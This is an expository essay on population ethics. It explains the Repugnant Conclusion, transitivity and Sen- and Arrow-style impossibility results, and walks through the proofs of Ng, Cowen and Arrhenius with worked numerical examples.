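# Transitivity, the Repugnant Conclusion and Sen-style impossibility results in population ethics

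## How populations of different sizes are compared

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that studies choices affecting how many people will live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. Its best-known problem is that several principles for ranking populations each look obvious but cannot all be true. Philosophers have proved this repeatedly, using a form of proof that the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in 1951 in work on voting and social choice, and that another economist, Amartya Sen, applied to individual liberty in 1970. To resolve the conflict, a few philosophers have proposed giving up an assumption that most people make without noticing, which is that "better than" is transitive (whenever one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third).

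The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved several of these results, describes two futures in *Précis Population Ethics* (2017). In one, people keep using up resources while their numbers rise, until each generation has perhaps ten billion members, most of them with short, hard lives in which the good moments barely outweigh the bad. In the other, after a period of adjustment, each generation has about one billion members, who live roughly as the luckiest people do today. Most people would say that the future with fewer people is better, but it is harder to say what general principle makes it so.

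Ordinary thinking about welfare is not much help in comparing populations of different sizes, because it usually takes a group of people as given and asks how to share things among them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who founded much of the field, imagines a 14-year-old girl deciding whether to have a child now. If she waits some years, she will have a different child and give that child a better start in life. Waiting would not be better for the first child, who would have a life worth living if born but would otherwise never exist. Still, most people think it would be better if she waited. Parfit's explanation is that when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle does not cover choices that change the number of people.

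That claim is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how to compare a population of one billion with one of ten billion. We can't simply extend it, because several principles agree with it when populations are the same size but disagree with each other when the sizes differ. Hilary Greaves illustrates this with total and average welfare in *Population axiology* (2017). If two outcomes each contain 1,000 people, the one with more total welfare always has the higher average too, so someone could judge every such case correctly without learning whether they care about the total or the average.

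### Lives, welfare and boxes

A welfare level measures how well a whole life goes for the person living it, so a life with a bad decade can still have a high welfare level. Theories of welfare differ about what makes a life go well (happiness, getting what one wants, or some list of good things), but the problems below arise under all of them.

The scale needs a zero, which Arrhenius defines in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022) using the parts of a life. Some parts make a life neither better nor worse for the person living it. For a hedonist, an experience that is neither pleasant nor painful is one example. A life is neutral, at zero, if it is exactly as good for the person as one of those parts. Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below it are bad for the people who have them.

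A life barely worth living has welfare just above zero, and how one pictures it makes a difference. In 1984 Parfit mentioned two kinds: a life with just enough ecstasy to make its agonies seem worth enduring, and a life of uniformly poor quality. He chose the second. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004, first published in 1986), he says that people with such lives never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes". He later found this too simple, because people like us with only muzak and potatoes might compose long poems in their heads and live fairly well, or might find such a life worse than nothing. So in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he asks readers to imagine beings with much simpler minds than ours.

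Parfit drew populations as boxes. The width of a box shows how many people there are, and the height shows how well off they are, so the area shows their total welfare. Everyone in a box has the same welfare level, which never happens in real life but keeps inequality out of the comparison. The exact heights are also a simplification, since Parfit thought that whether one person is better off than another, and by how much, is only a rough matter.

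Two example populations are enough for most purposes. A has 1,000 people at welfare 100, so its box is tall and thin. Z has 100,000 people at welfare 3, so its box is a hundred times as wide and very low.

Comparisons like this one are made "other things being equal". A larger population might involve some injustice, say, or the loss of a shared culture, but we set such differences aside and compare only numbers and welfare. As Arrhenius points out, anyone who thinks that welfare matters at all, at least when nothing else is at stake, has to take some view on A and Z. This includes people who reject the utilitarian claim that welfare is all that counts.

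### What "better" means here

A population axiology is a theory of which populations are better than others. "Better" here applies to outcomes, and calling one outcome better doesn't imply that anyone deserves praise or blame. In Parfit's example, it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not happened, though nobody did anything wrong. "At least as good as" means better or equally good.

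A relation is transitive if it carries along a chain. Parfit illustrates this with three men. If Tom is taller than Dick and Dick is taller than Harry, then Tom must be taller than Harry. "Friend of" does not work this way, since Tom may never have met his friend's friend. Nearly everyone assumes that "better than" behaves like "taller than", so that if X is better than Y, which is better than Z, X must also be better than Z. The full condition of transitivity applies the same rule to "at least as good as", and so it governs ties as well. (Weaker conditions exist, and Sen's work supplied several of them.)

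Completeness is a separate assumption. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Height gives a complete ranking of people, since for any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height. Careers may not have a complete ranking. Suppose that life as a fairly successful writer would be neither better nor worse for you than life as a doctor. If the two were equally good, then a slightly more successful life as a writer would be better than life as a doctor, because it would be better than the original writer's life. Often it isn't, which suggests that the original two lives are not equally good either, and that the ranking is therefore incomplete.

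In a complete ranking, "not worse than" means the same as "at least as good as". In an incomplete ranking, one life can be not worse than another without being at least as good, so "not worse than" is not always transitive. For example, the modest writer's life is not worse than the doctor's, and the doctor's is not worse than the better writer's, but the modest writer's life is worse than the better writer's. "Better than" can still be transitive, so a person can give up completeness and keep transitivity.

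Ranking outcomes also differs from saying which acts are permissible. In one of Parfit's cases, a couple could have another child whose life would be well worth living, and having the child would on balance be neither better nor worse for them or for anyone else. Even if the world would be better with this child in it, it does not follow that the couple must have the child. As Greaves notes, many moral theories allow people to give special weight to their own lives, or forbid certain acts however good the results, and those theories still need some account of which results are good. So the claim that Z is better than A presumably implies that there is some moral reason to prefer Z, which many people already find hard to accept, but it does not imply that anyone must bring Z about.

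### Total and average

Take a population X of n people with welfare levels w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ. The two most obvious axiologies are these:

- **Total view:** V(X) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- **Average view:** V(X) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

On each view, one population is better than another if its V is higher, and the two are equally good if their V is the same. The versions of both views worth discussing count everyone who ever lives. If an average covered only the people alive after some act, then, as Parfit points out, killing all but the most ecstatic would make things better, which is absurd.

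The total and average views disagree about the couple's child. If the child joins A with a welfare of 50 and no one else's welfare changes, the total rises from 100,000 to 100,050, so the total view counts the addition as an improvement. The average falls from 100 to about 99.95, so the average view counts it as a change for the worse, even though the child has a good life and nobody has lost anything. That conclusion is awkward, and at this point the total view seems more sensible.

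### The Repugnant Conclusion

But the total view also implies that Z is much better than A, because A's total is 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 and Z's is 100,000 × 3 = 300,000.

The same result holds for other figures. For any number of people n at any high welfare level h, and any level e above zero, however low, a population of more than nh/e people at level e has a larger total. Exceeding A's total takes 33,334 people at level 3, or ten million and one at level 0.01. Parfit's analogy is that the greatest quantity of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop.

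Parfit called the result the Repugnant Conclusion. His 1984 version starts with any population of ten billion or more people who all live very well. It holds that we can imagine a far bigger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though "its members have lives that are barely worth living". (A and Z reach this scale when multiplied by ten million, which gives ten billion people in A and a trillion in Z.) Later writers usually drop the ten billion and say "any population". Arrhenius traces the implication back to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who noted it in 1874.

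The argument depends heavily on where the neutral level is set. Suppose it was set three points too low, so that the people in Z have neutral lives. Z's total then drops from 300,000 to zero, while A's drops only to 97,000, so A ranks above Z on the total view. A ranks first on the average view in either case. The total view still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though, because a large enough population with lives just above the corrected level would have a higher total than A.

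Parfit found this hard to accept partly because he thought it false on its face. He called it "intrinsically repugnant", meaning that no further wrong, such as injustice between generations, explains what is bad about Z. If every generation in history lived as people do in Z, nobody would be worse off than anyone else who ever lived, yet Z would still seem worse than A. He gives a fuller reason in the later essay, where he writes that each life in Z is barely worth living and that most of the good things in life have disappeared. The loss of these good things troubled him at least as much as the low quality of each life. He thought Z would be less repugnant, though still hard to prefer, if the best experiences survived but were spread so thinly that each person had one of them once.

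Parfit also took seriously the complaint that the case is too far-fetched to matter, because the world's resources could not support the trillion people in Z and so no one will ever face a choice between A and Z. He replied that this obstacle is merely technical. We can easily imagine a life barely worth living, and then a great many such lives. A principle that ranks Z above A does so whether or not anyone can bring Z about. He gives a parallel in a note to the later essay. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters must say that a painless end to all life would be best. If that person firmly believes such an end would be terrible, they cannot defend their view by adding that nobody is able to arrange it.

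Rejecting the total view, though the natural response, is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit also described long chains of outcomes that end at a world like Z, even though each step looks like an improvement for reasons that have little to do with totals. Each step supports only the claim that one outcome is better than the one before it. Transitivity is needed to conclude that the last outcome is better than the first.

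Rejecting transitivity is therefore one way to avoid the conclusion. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists it among many others, but says that the theories on its list tend to have other implications that are just as hard to believe. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" is not transitive across such chains. Others would rather accept Z, reject one of the steps, or leave some populations unranked. It remains an open question which of these to choose, and whether transitivity can be given up at all or is part of what "better" means.

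## Sen's theorem and the weaker forms of consistency

Parfit's chains need transitivity to connect the last outcome to the first. In 1970 Sen published a kind of proof that does not need it, because the principles produce a circle of judgments. Sen asked whether a society can always respect both individual liberty and unanimous preferences. Population ethicists later borrowed the form of his proof.

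Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a social ranking, which orders the options from better to worse for society as a whole. Each person's own ranking is complete and transitive. Sen imposed three conditions on the rule:

- **Unrestricted domain:** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
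- **Weak Pareto:** If everyone prefers x to y, then x is socially better than y.
- **Minimal liberalism:** At least two people each have at least one pair of options on which they are decisive. Whichever option in the pair that person prefers is socially better, whatever anyone else prefers.

The theorem is that no rule meeting these conditions always yields a best option, meaning one that is at least as good as every other available option. Sen had in mind pairs that differ only in a private matter, such as whether your own walls are pink or white. Minimal liberalism is a weak condition, because most liberals would want everyone to have the say over a great many such pairs.

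### One copy of a book

Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

| | Most preferred | Next | Least preferred |
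|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

The conditions then settle all three comparisons:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business, and he prefers that nobody does. By minimal liberalism, nobody reading is better than Prude reading.
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, and he prefers to read it. So Lewd reading is better than nobody reading.
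3. Both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading. By weak Pareto, Prude reading is better than Lewd reading.

So Lewd reading is better than nobody reading, which is better than Prude reading, which is better than Lewd reading. Every option is worse than one of the others, so none is best. Letting the rule leave some pairs unranked wouldn't help, because the conditions already rank every pair.

The general proof has three cases. If two people are decisive over the same pair, a contradiction follows whenever they disagree about it. If their pairs have one option in common, the book example applies. If their pairs have nothing in common, suppose one person is decisive over w and x and the other over y and z. Let the first person rank the options z, w, x, y from best to worst, let the second rank them x, y, z, w, and let everyone else prefer x to y and z to w. Then w is better than x because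 the first person is decisive, and y is better than z because the second is. Since everyone prefers x to y and z to w, x is also better than y and z is better than w, which completes a cycle of four options.

Each judgment in the circle comes directly from one of the conditions, so the proof doesn't depend on inferring that one option is better than another from how each compares with a third. As Sen put it, the theorem requires "merely the existence of a best alternative in each choice situation".

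The mathematician Donald Saari, in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, thinks the circle is unsurprising, because minimal liberalism makes the rule ignore some of what people prefer. If Prude alone settles one pair, Lewd's ranking of that pair has no effect, and Prude's ranking of Lewd's pair has no effect either. If those two ineffective preferences were reversed, both men would have the same circular preferences, and weak Pareto alone would require a circular social ranking. A rule that satisfies minimal liberalism has to give the same result with or without the reversal, so the circle appears even when the men's preferences are consistent. Saari's remedy is to use procedures that take in more information about each person's ranking.

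### How Arrow's theorem uses transitivity

Arrow's theorem does depend on transitivity. Sen (1999) informally lists its conditions in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. A rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking must produce a complete and fully transitive result from every combination of individual rankings, and must respect unanimous preferences. The social ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence. There must also be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail. With at least three options and a finite number of people (two or more), no rule meets all of these conditions.

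A standard proof shows that a group's power over one pair spreads to every pair, and then that the group can always shrink. Suppose a group gets its way on x against y even when everyone else disagrees. Let its members rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. Then x is better than y because the group gets its way, and y is better than z because everyone agrees, so by transitivity x is better than z. Everyone else may rank x against z in any way, so by independence the group gets its way on that pair too. Similar arguments extend its power to all other pairs.

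We can divide the group into Reds and Blues. The Reds rank the options x, y, z, the Blues rank them y, z, x, and everyone outside the group ranks them z, x, y. The whole group prefers y to z, so y is better than z. If x is also better than z, the Reds have prevailed even though everyone else prefers z to x. If x is not better than z, then z is at least as good as x, so full transitivity makes y better than x, which only the Blues prefer. Either way, a smaller group now has the power. Weak Pareto gives this power to society as a whole, so starting there and repeating the argument eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

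### Quasi-transitivity and acyclicity

A ranking is quasi-transitive if strict betterness is transitive, even if equal goodness is not. Suppose someone can't taste a single grain of sugar in coffee, and so finds any two cups that differ by one grain equally good. Across a hundred cups, each with one more grain than the last, the first and last may taste so different that the person prefers one to the other. This violates full transitivity, but the person's strict preferences may still be transitive.

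Acyclicity is weaker, requiring only that no chain of strict betterness leads back to its starting point. A ranking can be acyclic without being quasi-transitive, as when x is better than y, y is better than z, and x and z are equally good.

A voting rule can produce this ranking. Suppose that four people vote, and one option counts as better than another only if at least three of them prefer it. Otherwise the two count as equally good. Two voters rank the options x, y, z, one ranks them y, z, x, and one ranks them z, x, y. Three people prefer x to y, and three prefer y to z, but the four split evenly between x and z.

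Acyclicity still guarantees that every finite menu has an undominated option, meaning one that is not worse than anything else on the menu. If you start with any option and repeatedly move to a better one, you can never return to an option you have left, because that would complete a circle. Since the menu is finite, you must eventually reach an option with nothing better on the menu. The converse also holds, because the options in any circle form a menu on which every option is worse than another. For finite menus, acyclicity is therefore equivalent to the condition that population ethicists call Maximality. If the ranking is also complete, an undominated option is at least as good as all the others, so it is a best option.

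The argument does not extend to infinite menus. The total view ranks populations transitively, but if the menu contains every possible population, then for each one there is another with a higher total.

These conditions apply to rankings, but we can also impose consistency conditions directly on choices. A choice function specifies which options are permissible on each menu, and it must allow at least one. Sen's Property alpha requires that an option permissible on a menu stay permissible when other options are removed. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen gave the example that a world champion from Pakistan must also be the champion of Pakistan.

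Choosing undominated options always satisfies Property alpha, because if nothing on the larger menu is better than x, nothing on the smaller one is either. But when betterness runs in a circle, a choice function violates Property alpha if it must allow at least one option from every menu and only the better of any two. In the book example, suppose it allows Prude to read the book when all three outcomes are available. If Lewd reading it is no longer an option, only Prude reading and nobody reading are left. Nobody reading is better, so Prude reading is no longer permissible. The same thing happens whichever outcome we start with.

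One could instead let the ranking itself depend on which options are available. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) uses "fixity" for the requirement that a single social ranking governs choice whatever the options are. He attributes Arrow's result chiefly to the combination of fixity and independence.

### What weaker consistency achieved in voting theory

Sen's Pareto extension rule shows that quasi-transitivity is enough to avoid Arrow's dictator. Under this rule, one option is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. If two people disagree about a pair, the options count as equally good. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, give an example with three people who rank the options x, y, z; y, x, z; and x, z, y. Everyone prefers x to z, so x is better. They disagree about the other two pairs, so x and y are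 equally good, as are y and z. This ranking is not fully transitive, but strict betterness under the rule always is, because each person's preferences are transitive.

Nobody is a dictator under the Pareto extension rule, but anyone can prevent one option from counting as better than another by disagreeing. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969–70, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (2014) proved that something similar happens under any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions and produces a complete, quasi-transitive ranking. Every such rule gives power to an oligarchy. When the oligarchs all agree, they get their way whatever anyone else wants, and when two of them disagree, the options count as equally good.

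The proof of Arrow's theorem shows why. A group's power over one pair still extends to all the others, because that step uses only strict betterness. But the argument with the Reds and Blues can fail. If y is better than z, and x and z are equally good, quasi-transitivity does not imply that y is better than x. The group may therefore stop shrinking while it still has several members.

Gibbard called this arrangement a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the rule in the old Polish parliament that let a single deputy block a law. He thought it a poor way to govern, since a small oligarchy is undemocratic and a large one can rarely agree on anything. Under the Pareto extension rule, everyone belongs to the oligarchy.

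Keeping full transitivity but giving up completeness leads to much the same result. Duddy and Piggins describe a theorem by the economist John Weymark in which there is still an oligarchy, but when its members disagree, the options are unranked rather than equally good. Requiring slightly more than quasi-transitivity can even lead to a dictator again, as Blair and Pollak showed for semiorders in *Collective rationality and dictatorship*. Semiorders are rankings, like the coffee drinker's, in which a difference matters only once it passes a fixed threshold.

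With three options, acyclicity also allows the rule requiring three votes out of four, which has no dictator and no oligarchy. This rule never produces a circle, because at most one voter can oppose each of the circle's three judgments. At least one of the four voters would therefore have to agree with all three, and nobody with transitive preferences can do that.

With four options the rule fails. Suppose the voters rank them, from best to worst, wxyz, xyzw, yzwx and zwxy. Then three voters prefer w to x, three prefer x to y, three prefer y to z and three prefer z to w. The only way to break this cycle is to let at least one of the lone dissenters block the other three voters.

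This is why vetoes return as the number of options grows. Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, found that vetoes characterise acyclic rules that treat all options alike and never count extra support against an option, provided that individuals have no ties in their own rankings. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, dropped those two requirements on the rule and kept all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity. They showed that when there are more options than people, somebody must be able to veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100 percent.

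Sen's liberal paradox is closely related to these results. Banks (1995), in *Acyclic social choice from finite sets*, derived both the paradox and Blau and Deb's theorem from characterisations of acyclic rules. Giving up consistency conditions entirely doesn't solve Arrow's problem either, since Sen proved a similar impossibility without imposing any internal consistency on social choice.

### Sen's case for incomplete rankings

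Sen also argued that a moral theory does not need to rank every pair of options. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) asks us to imagine that terrorists have threatened to destroy the historic city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. A man named Ashraf can prevent one of these but not both. Sen thinks that Ashraf could reason as carefully as possible and still conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. His reasoning would be complete even though it left the two outcomes unranked.

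Such a person can still make many firm judgments. Ashraf may have no doubt, for example, that losing Nineveh would be better than losing the whole of Iraq. If both of the original outcomes are better than every other option, it is reasonable to choose either of them and unreasonable to choose anything else. Sen calls an option "maximal" if no other option is better, and "optimal" if it is at least as good as every other. He thinks reasoned choice requires only maximality. In his version of the story of Buridan's ass, the ass starved between two haystacks because it insisted on finding the best one, when either would have been much better than starving.

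Sen distinguishes "assertive" incompleteness, which remains when the reasoning is finished, from "tentative" incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove. A person may have to act in either case. Sen accepts that, on this view, reasoning alone does not determine which maximal option to choose, but argues that important decisions often need only a partial ranking. For example, Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could agree that abolishing slavery would be an improvement without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like.

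Incomplete rankings still need to be consistent. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, discusses the economist Kotaro Suzumura's condition, which rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" judgments that contains a strict "better". This condition is stronger than acyclicity but allows pairs to be unranked.

### What applies to populations

Much of this theory has no counterpart in population ethics. A population axiology compares outcomes directly, without combining votes or giving anyone a right to decide between two outcomes. It has no dictators, oligarchs or vetoes, so the disappointing results in voting theory are not evidence that weakening transitivity would be equally disappointing here. Saari's remedy has no obvious application either, because there is no set of individual rankings from which to draw more information.

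Population ethics also allows comparisons between one person's welfare and another's, which Arrow excluded. Sen explains in his Nobel lecture that even limited comparisons of this kind are enough to escape Arrow's impossibility. Population ethicists put everyone's welfare on a common scale, and their principles still conflict, so the conflict is not just Arrow's theorem applied to a new subject.

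The form of Sen's proof applies to population ethics. One can look for principles that each settle a particular comparison, and then for populations that these principles together rank in a cycle. Other writers have proved population theorems this way, using the same weaker consistency conditions. Sen himself did not, and his work on population is about fertility and coercion.

Sen's advice about interpreting impossibility results is also useful in population ethics. Adding principles narrows down the acceptable theories, and once only one is left, adding another principle may leave none. An impossibility result is therefore a reason to examine whether each principle is as reasonable as it looked, rather than to give up on the subject.

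How strong a consistency condition a proof needs depends on whether its principles imply that an outcome is "better" or only "not worse". Suppose that x is better than y, y is better than z, and z is not worse than x. Quasi-transitivity rules this out, because it implies that x is better than z, but acyclicity allows it. If z is instead better than x, the three judgments form a strict circle, which violates acyclicity as well.

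## The principles that cannot all be true

Parfit set out the first conflict of this kind in 1984 and called it the Mere Addition Paradox. A mere addition is a group of extra people whose lives are worth living, who affect nobody else, and whose existence involves no injustice. In Parfit's example, the extra group is as large as the original one, and neither group knows that the other exists.

Suppose that 1,000 people live at welfare 100 and we add another 1,000 at 50. It is hard to see how this could make things worse, since the original people lose nothing and the new people have lives well worth living. Now suppose that all 2,000 people live at 80 instead. This seems better still, because the original people lose 20 each but the others gain 30, which raises total welfare from 150,000 to 160,000 and removes the inequality. But if both judgments are right, then 1,000 people at 100 is not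 a better outcome than 2,000 people at 80, and many people think it is.

We can also repeat the two steps. If each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth, then after sixteen rounds there are about 65.5 million people with a welfare of 2.8. On a complete and transitive ranking, this population is better than the original thousand people.

### Ng's shorter proof

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, showed that two principles are enough to reach a population like Z without the intermediate rounds:

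- **Mere Addition:** Adding lives worth living, with nobody else affected, does not make an outcome worse.
- **Non-Anti-Egalitarianism:** Of two populations of equal size, a perfectly equal one with higher total welfare is better than an unequal one.

The proof uses two populations besides A and Z. A+ is A plus 99,000 people at welfare 1. A* is the same as A+, except that the first 1,000 people are slightly better off.

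| | Lives | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 100 and 99,000 at 1 | 199,000 | 1.99 |
| A* | 1,000 at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Z | 100,000 at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

The proof has three lines:

1. A+ is not worse than A, by Mere Addition.
2. Z is better than A+, by Non-Anti-Egalitarianism.
3. Therefore A is not at least as good as Z, by transitivity.

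The argument uses transitivity only at line 3. Z is better than A+, so if A were at least as good as Z, A would also be better than A+, which contradicts line 1. If the ranking is complete, Z is therefore better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

Ng's own example, which the blog post *No Theory X in Shining Armour* quotes, is more extreme. It starts with a billion people at a billion units of welfare each, adds a billion trillion people at 1 unit each, and then gives everyone 1.01 units. Parfit gave the name "Theory X" to the theory he was looking for, which would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and solve the Mere Addition Paradox without other unacceptable results. Ng concluded that no such theory exists.

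With A* in place of A+, each step is a strict improvement. This version replaces Mere Addition with Dominance Addition, the principle that an outcome is better if everyone in the original population is made better off and lives worth living are added.

1. A* is better than A, by Dominance Addition.
2. Z is better than A*, by Non-Anti-Egalitarianism.
3. Therefore Z is better than A, by transitivity.

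This argument doesn't require completeness, and it requires transitivity only for "better than" (quasi-transitivity). It also works for any population of excellent lives. If n people live at level h, we can raise each of them by one point and add more than n(h − 2)/2 people at level 1. Putting everyone at level 3 then gives a higher total. For A, that means adding more than 49,000 people.

The conflict is therefore with the principle of Quality, which holds that some population of excellent lives is better than any population of lives barely worth living. If A is such a population, then A is better than Z, Z is better than A*, and A* is better than A. This is a circle of the kind Sen used. (A later section asks whether giving up transitivity can help with it.)

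### Objections to the principles

Mere Addition is the most disputed of these principles. It is appealing because nobody has any complaint about A+. The first 1,000 people are just as well off as in A, and the other 99,000 have lives worth living. One objection is that A is perfectly equal and A+ is very unequal. *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change* discusses this objection and Parfit's reply that inequality does not make an outcome worse when it arises only because extra people exist, as it does in A+.

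A more serious objection is that 99 percent of the people in A+ have lives barely worth living. Anyone who dislikes Z for its drabness has a similar reason to dislike A+, which is nearly as drab and where most people are worse off than anyone in Z. Perhaps adding so many of these lives to an excellent world makes it worse as a whole, even though it is worse for nobody. But this requires accepting that an outcome can be much worse without being worse for anyone, which many philosophers find mysterious.

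Dominance Addition looks safer because the original people gain. In an update to the same blog post, Ng uses a similar case against the average view. Suppose the welfare of 100 million people rises from 100 to 110, while another 100 million people come into existence at 80. Average welfare falls from 100 to 95, so the change is for the worse on the average view.

But Dominance Addition probably gets most of its plausibility from Mere Addition. If adding 99,000 people at welfare 1 is bad, there is no obvious reason why giving each of the original 1,000 people one extra point should always make up for it. Someone who rejects Mere Addition therefore has little reason to accept Dominance Addition.

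Non-Anti-Egalitarianism is harder to reject. Z has a higher total than A+, a higher average and no inequality, so total utilitarians, average utilitarians and egalitarians should all prefer it. The main worry is that the best-off people fall from 100 to 3 so that everyone else can rise from 1 to 3. If those thousand people had all the great music and deep friendship in the world, then Z has none, and the others get a little more muzak and a few more potatoes. One might think that no number of such small gains makes up for the loss. The drawback of that view is that it also applies when exactly the same people exist in both outcomes, so it affects ordinary questions about distribution as well as population ethics.

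The usual objection to Quality is that our reaction to Z isn't reliable. Ng suspects that people find Z repugnant because they can't grasp very large numbers, or because they are partial to worlds that resemble their own.

### Cowen's theorem about conflicting values

Both the worry about Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and the case for Quality depend on whether enough small benefits can outweigh the loss of everything else. The economist Tyler Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, treats this as a general problem about combining values, and argues that no theory that ranks outcomes by their values can meet four conditions:

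- **Universal domain:** The theory ranks all outcomes.
- **Value of total utility:** More total welfare makes an outcome better in at least one respect, though not necessarily overall.
- **Value pluralism:** More than one value matters, and no single value can outweigh all the others merely because there is enough of it.
- **Nonvanishing value:** Large additions to a value never become negligible, however much of it there already is.

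Suppose A has dignity and culture, Z has neither, and we keep adding people to Z. Either the extra welfare eventually outweighs Z's lack of dignity and culture, which violates value pluralism, or further welfare eventually counts for almost nothing, which violates nonvanishing value.

A cap on the value of welfare illustrates the second problem. Suppose a total welfare of T contributes 100 × T/(T + 100,000) points, so that A gets 50 points for its welfare and Z gets 75. If A's culture is worth another 60 points, A scores 110. A population like Z can never reach 100, however large it grows, so the cap avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But in a world with a total welfare of a billion, welfare already contributes about 99.99 points. Adding any number of people with wonderful lives would add less than a hundredth of a point, and a tiny loss of culture would outweigh it.

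Cowen thinks that nonvanishing value is the weakest of the four conditions but doubts that giving it up solves the problem. If the value of extra lives shrinks as numbers grow, then discovering that a census had missed many people, or that intelligent aliens exist, would change how much a human life is worth. Cowen calls rejecting universal domain "a surrender, not a solution", because if we couldn't compare Z with A, we would have no reason to find Z repugnant.

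Cowen compares the theorem to Arrow's, which showed that cycles in majority voting are one instance of a problem that affects voting rules in general. Cowen thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is likewise one instance of a problem that affects any attempt to combine ethical values. The comparison is helpful but limited, because Cowen's theorem has no voters and its proof doesn't produce a cycle. The theorem gives each outcome a numerical score, so it assumes transitivity from the start. Assuming value pluralism also comes close to assuming that the Repugnant Conclusion is false, as Cowen more or less admits. The theorem clarifies the conflict, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who was already willing to accept Z.

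### Arrhenius's sixth theorem

Rejecting Mere Addition and Dominance Addition would still block Ng's argument. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, pointed out that earlier proofs all used some version of Mere Addition, and he went on to look for proofs with weaker premises. He eventually produced six theorems. The sixth, which Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, considers the most compelling, has five conditions:

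- **Egalitarian Dominance:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** If one person loses slightly, and enough other people rise from lives barely worth living to excellent lives, the result is at least as good. The same number is enough whoever else exists.
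- **Non-Elitism:** If one person loses slightly, and enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level, the result is at least as good. (Everyone else's welfare must lie between the highest and lowest levels involved.)
- **Weak Non-Sadism:** There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** There is some number of very bad lives such that, whatever population we start with, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding the very bad lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

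These conditions are much weaker than the earlier principles. Someone who thinks that adding people at welfare 1 can make the world worse may still agree that it can't be worse than adding a large number of people in agony. A stronger condition would compare good lives with any number of bad ones, and a theory that violates it implies what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Similarly, Weak Quality Addition rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also contains many terrible lives, and someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion may still reject that.

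The proof builds a chain of populations in which each is at least as good as the one before it, and shows that the first is also at least as good as the final one. The full proof uses letters for the numbers of people, but an example with specific numbers shows how it works. Suppose ten lives at welfare −97 are enough bad lives for both Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition. Suppose also that raising one person from welfare 3 to 100 always makes up for a one-point loss to somebody else.

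| | Lives | Why it is at least as good as the previous population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 at 100 and 1,010 at 3 | |
| 2 | 3,000 at 100 and 10 at −97 | General Non-Extreme Priority |
| 3 | 3,000 at 100 and 997,000 at 1 | Weak Non-Sadism |
| 4 | 1,000,000 at 2 | Non-Elitism |
| 5 | 1,000,000 at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance, which makes it better |
| 6 | 1,000 at 100, 998,990 at 3 and 10 at −97 | General Non-Extreme Priority |

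From population 1 to population 2, ten people fall from 3 to −97. Each loses 100 points in one-point steps, making 1,000 slight losses. Raising 1,000 other people from 3 to 100 makes up for these losses.

Population 3 then replaces the ten bad lives with 997,000 lives at welfare 1. By Weak Non-Sadism, this is at least as good, however many of these lives we add.

The next step lowers 3,000 people from 100 to 2 and raises everyone else from 1 to 2. Non-Elitism covers only slight losses, so we have to apply it repeatedly. The people at 100 first fall to 99 while some of the people at 1 rise to join them. This larger group then falls to 98 while more people rise to join it, and so on. The example uses a population of one million for readability, but the proof may need far more people. Even if one person's gain makes up for each slight loss, the group doubles at each of 98 steps and ends up with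 about 10³³ people. That number is still finite, and Weak Non-Sadism lets us add as many people as we need.

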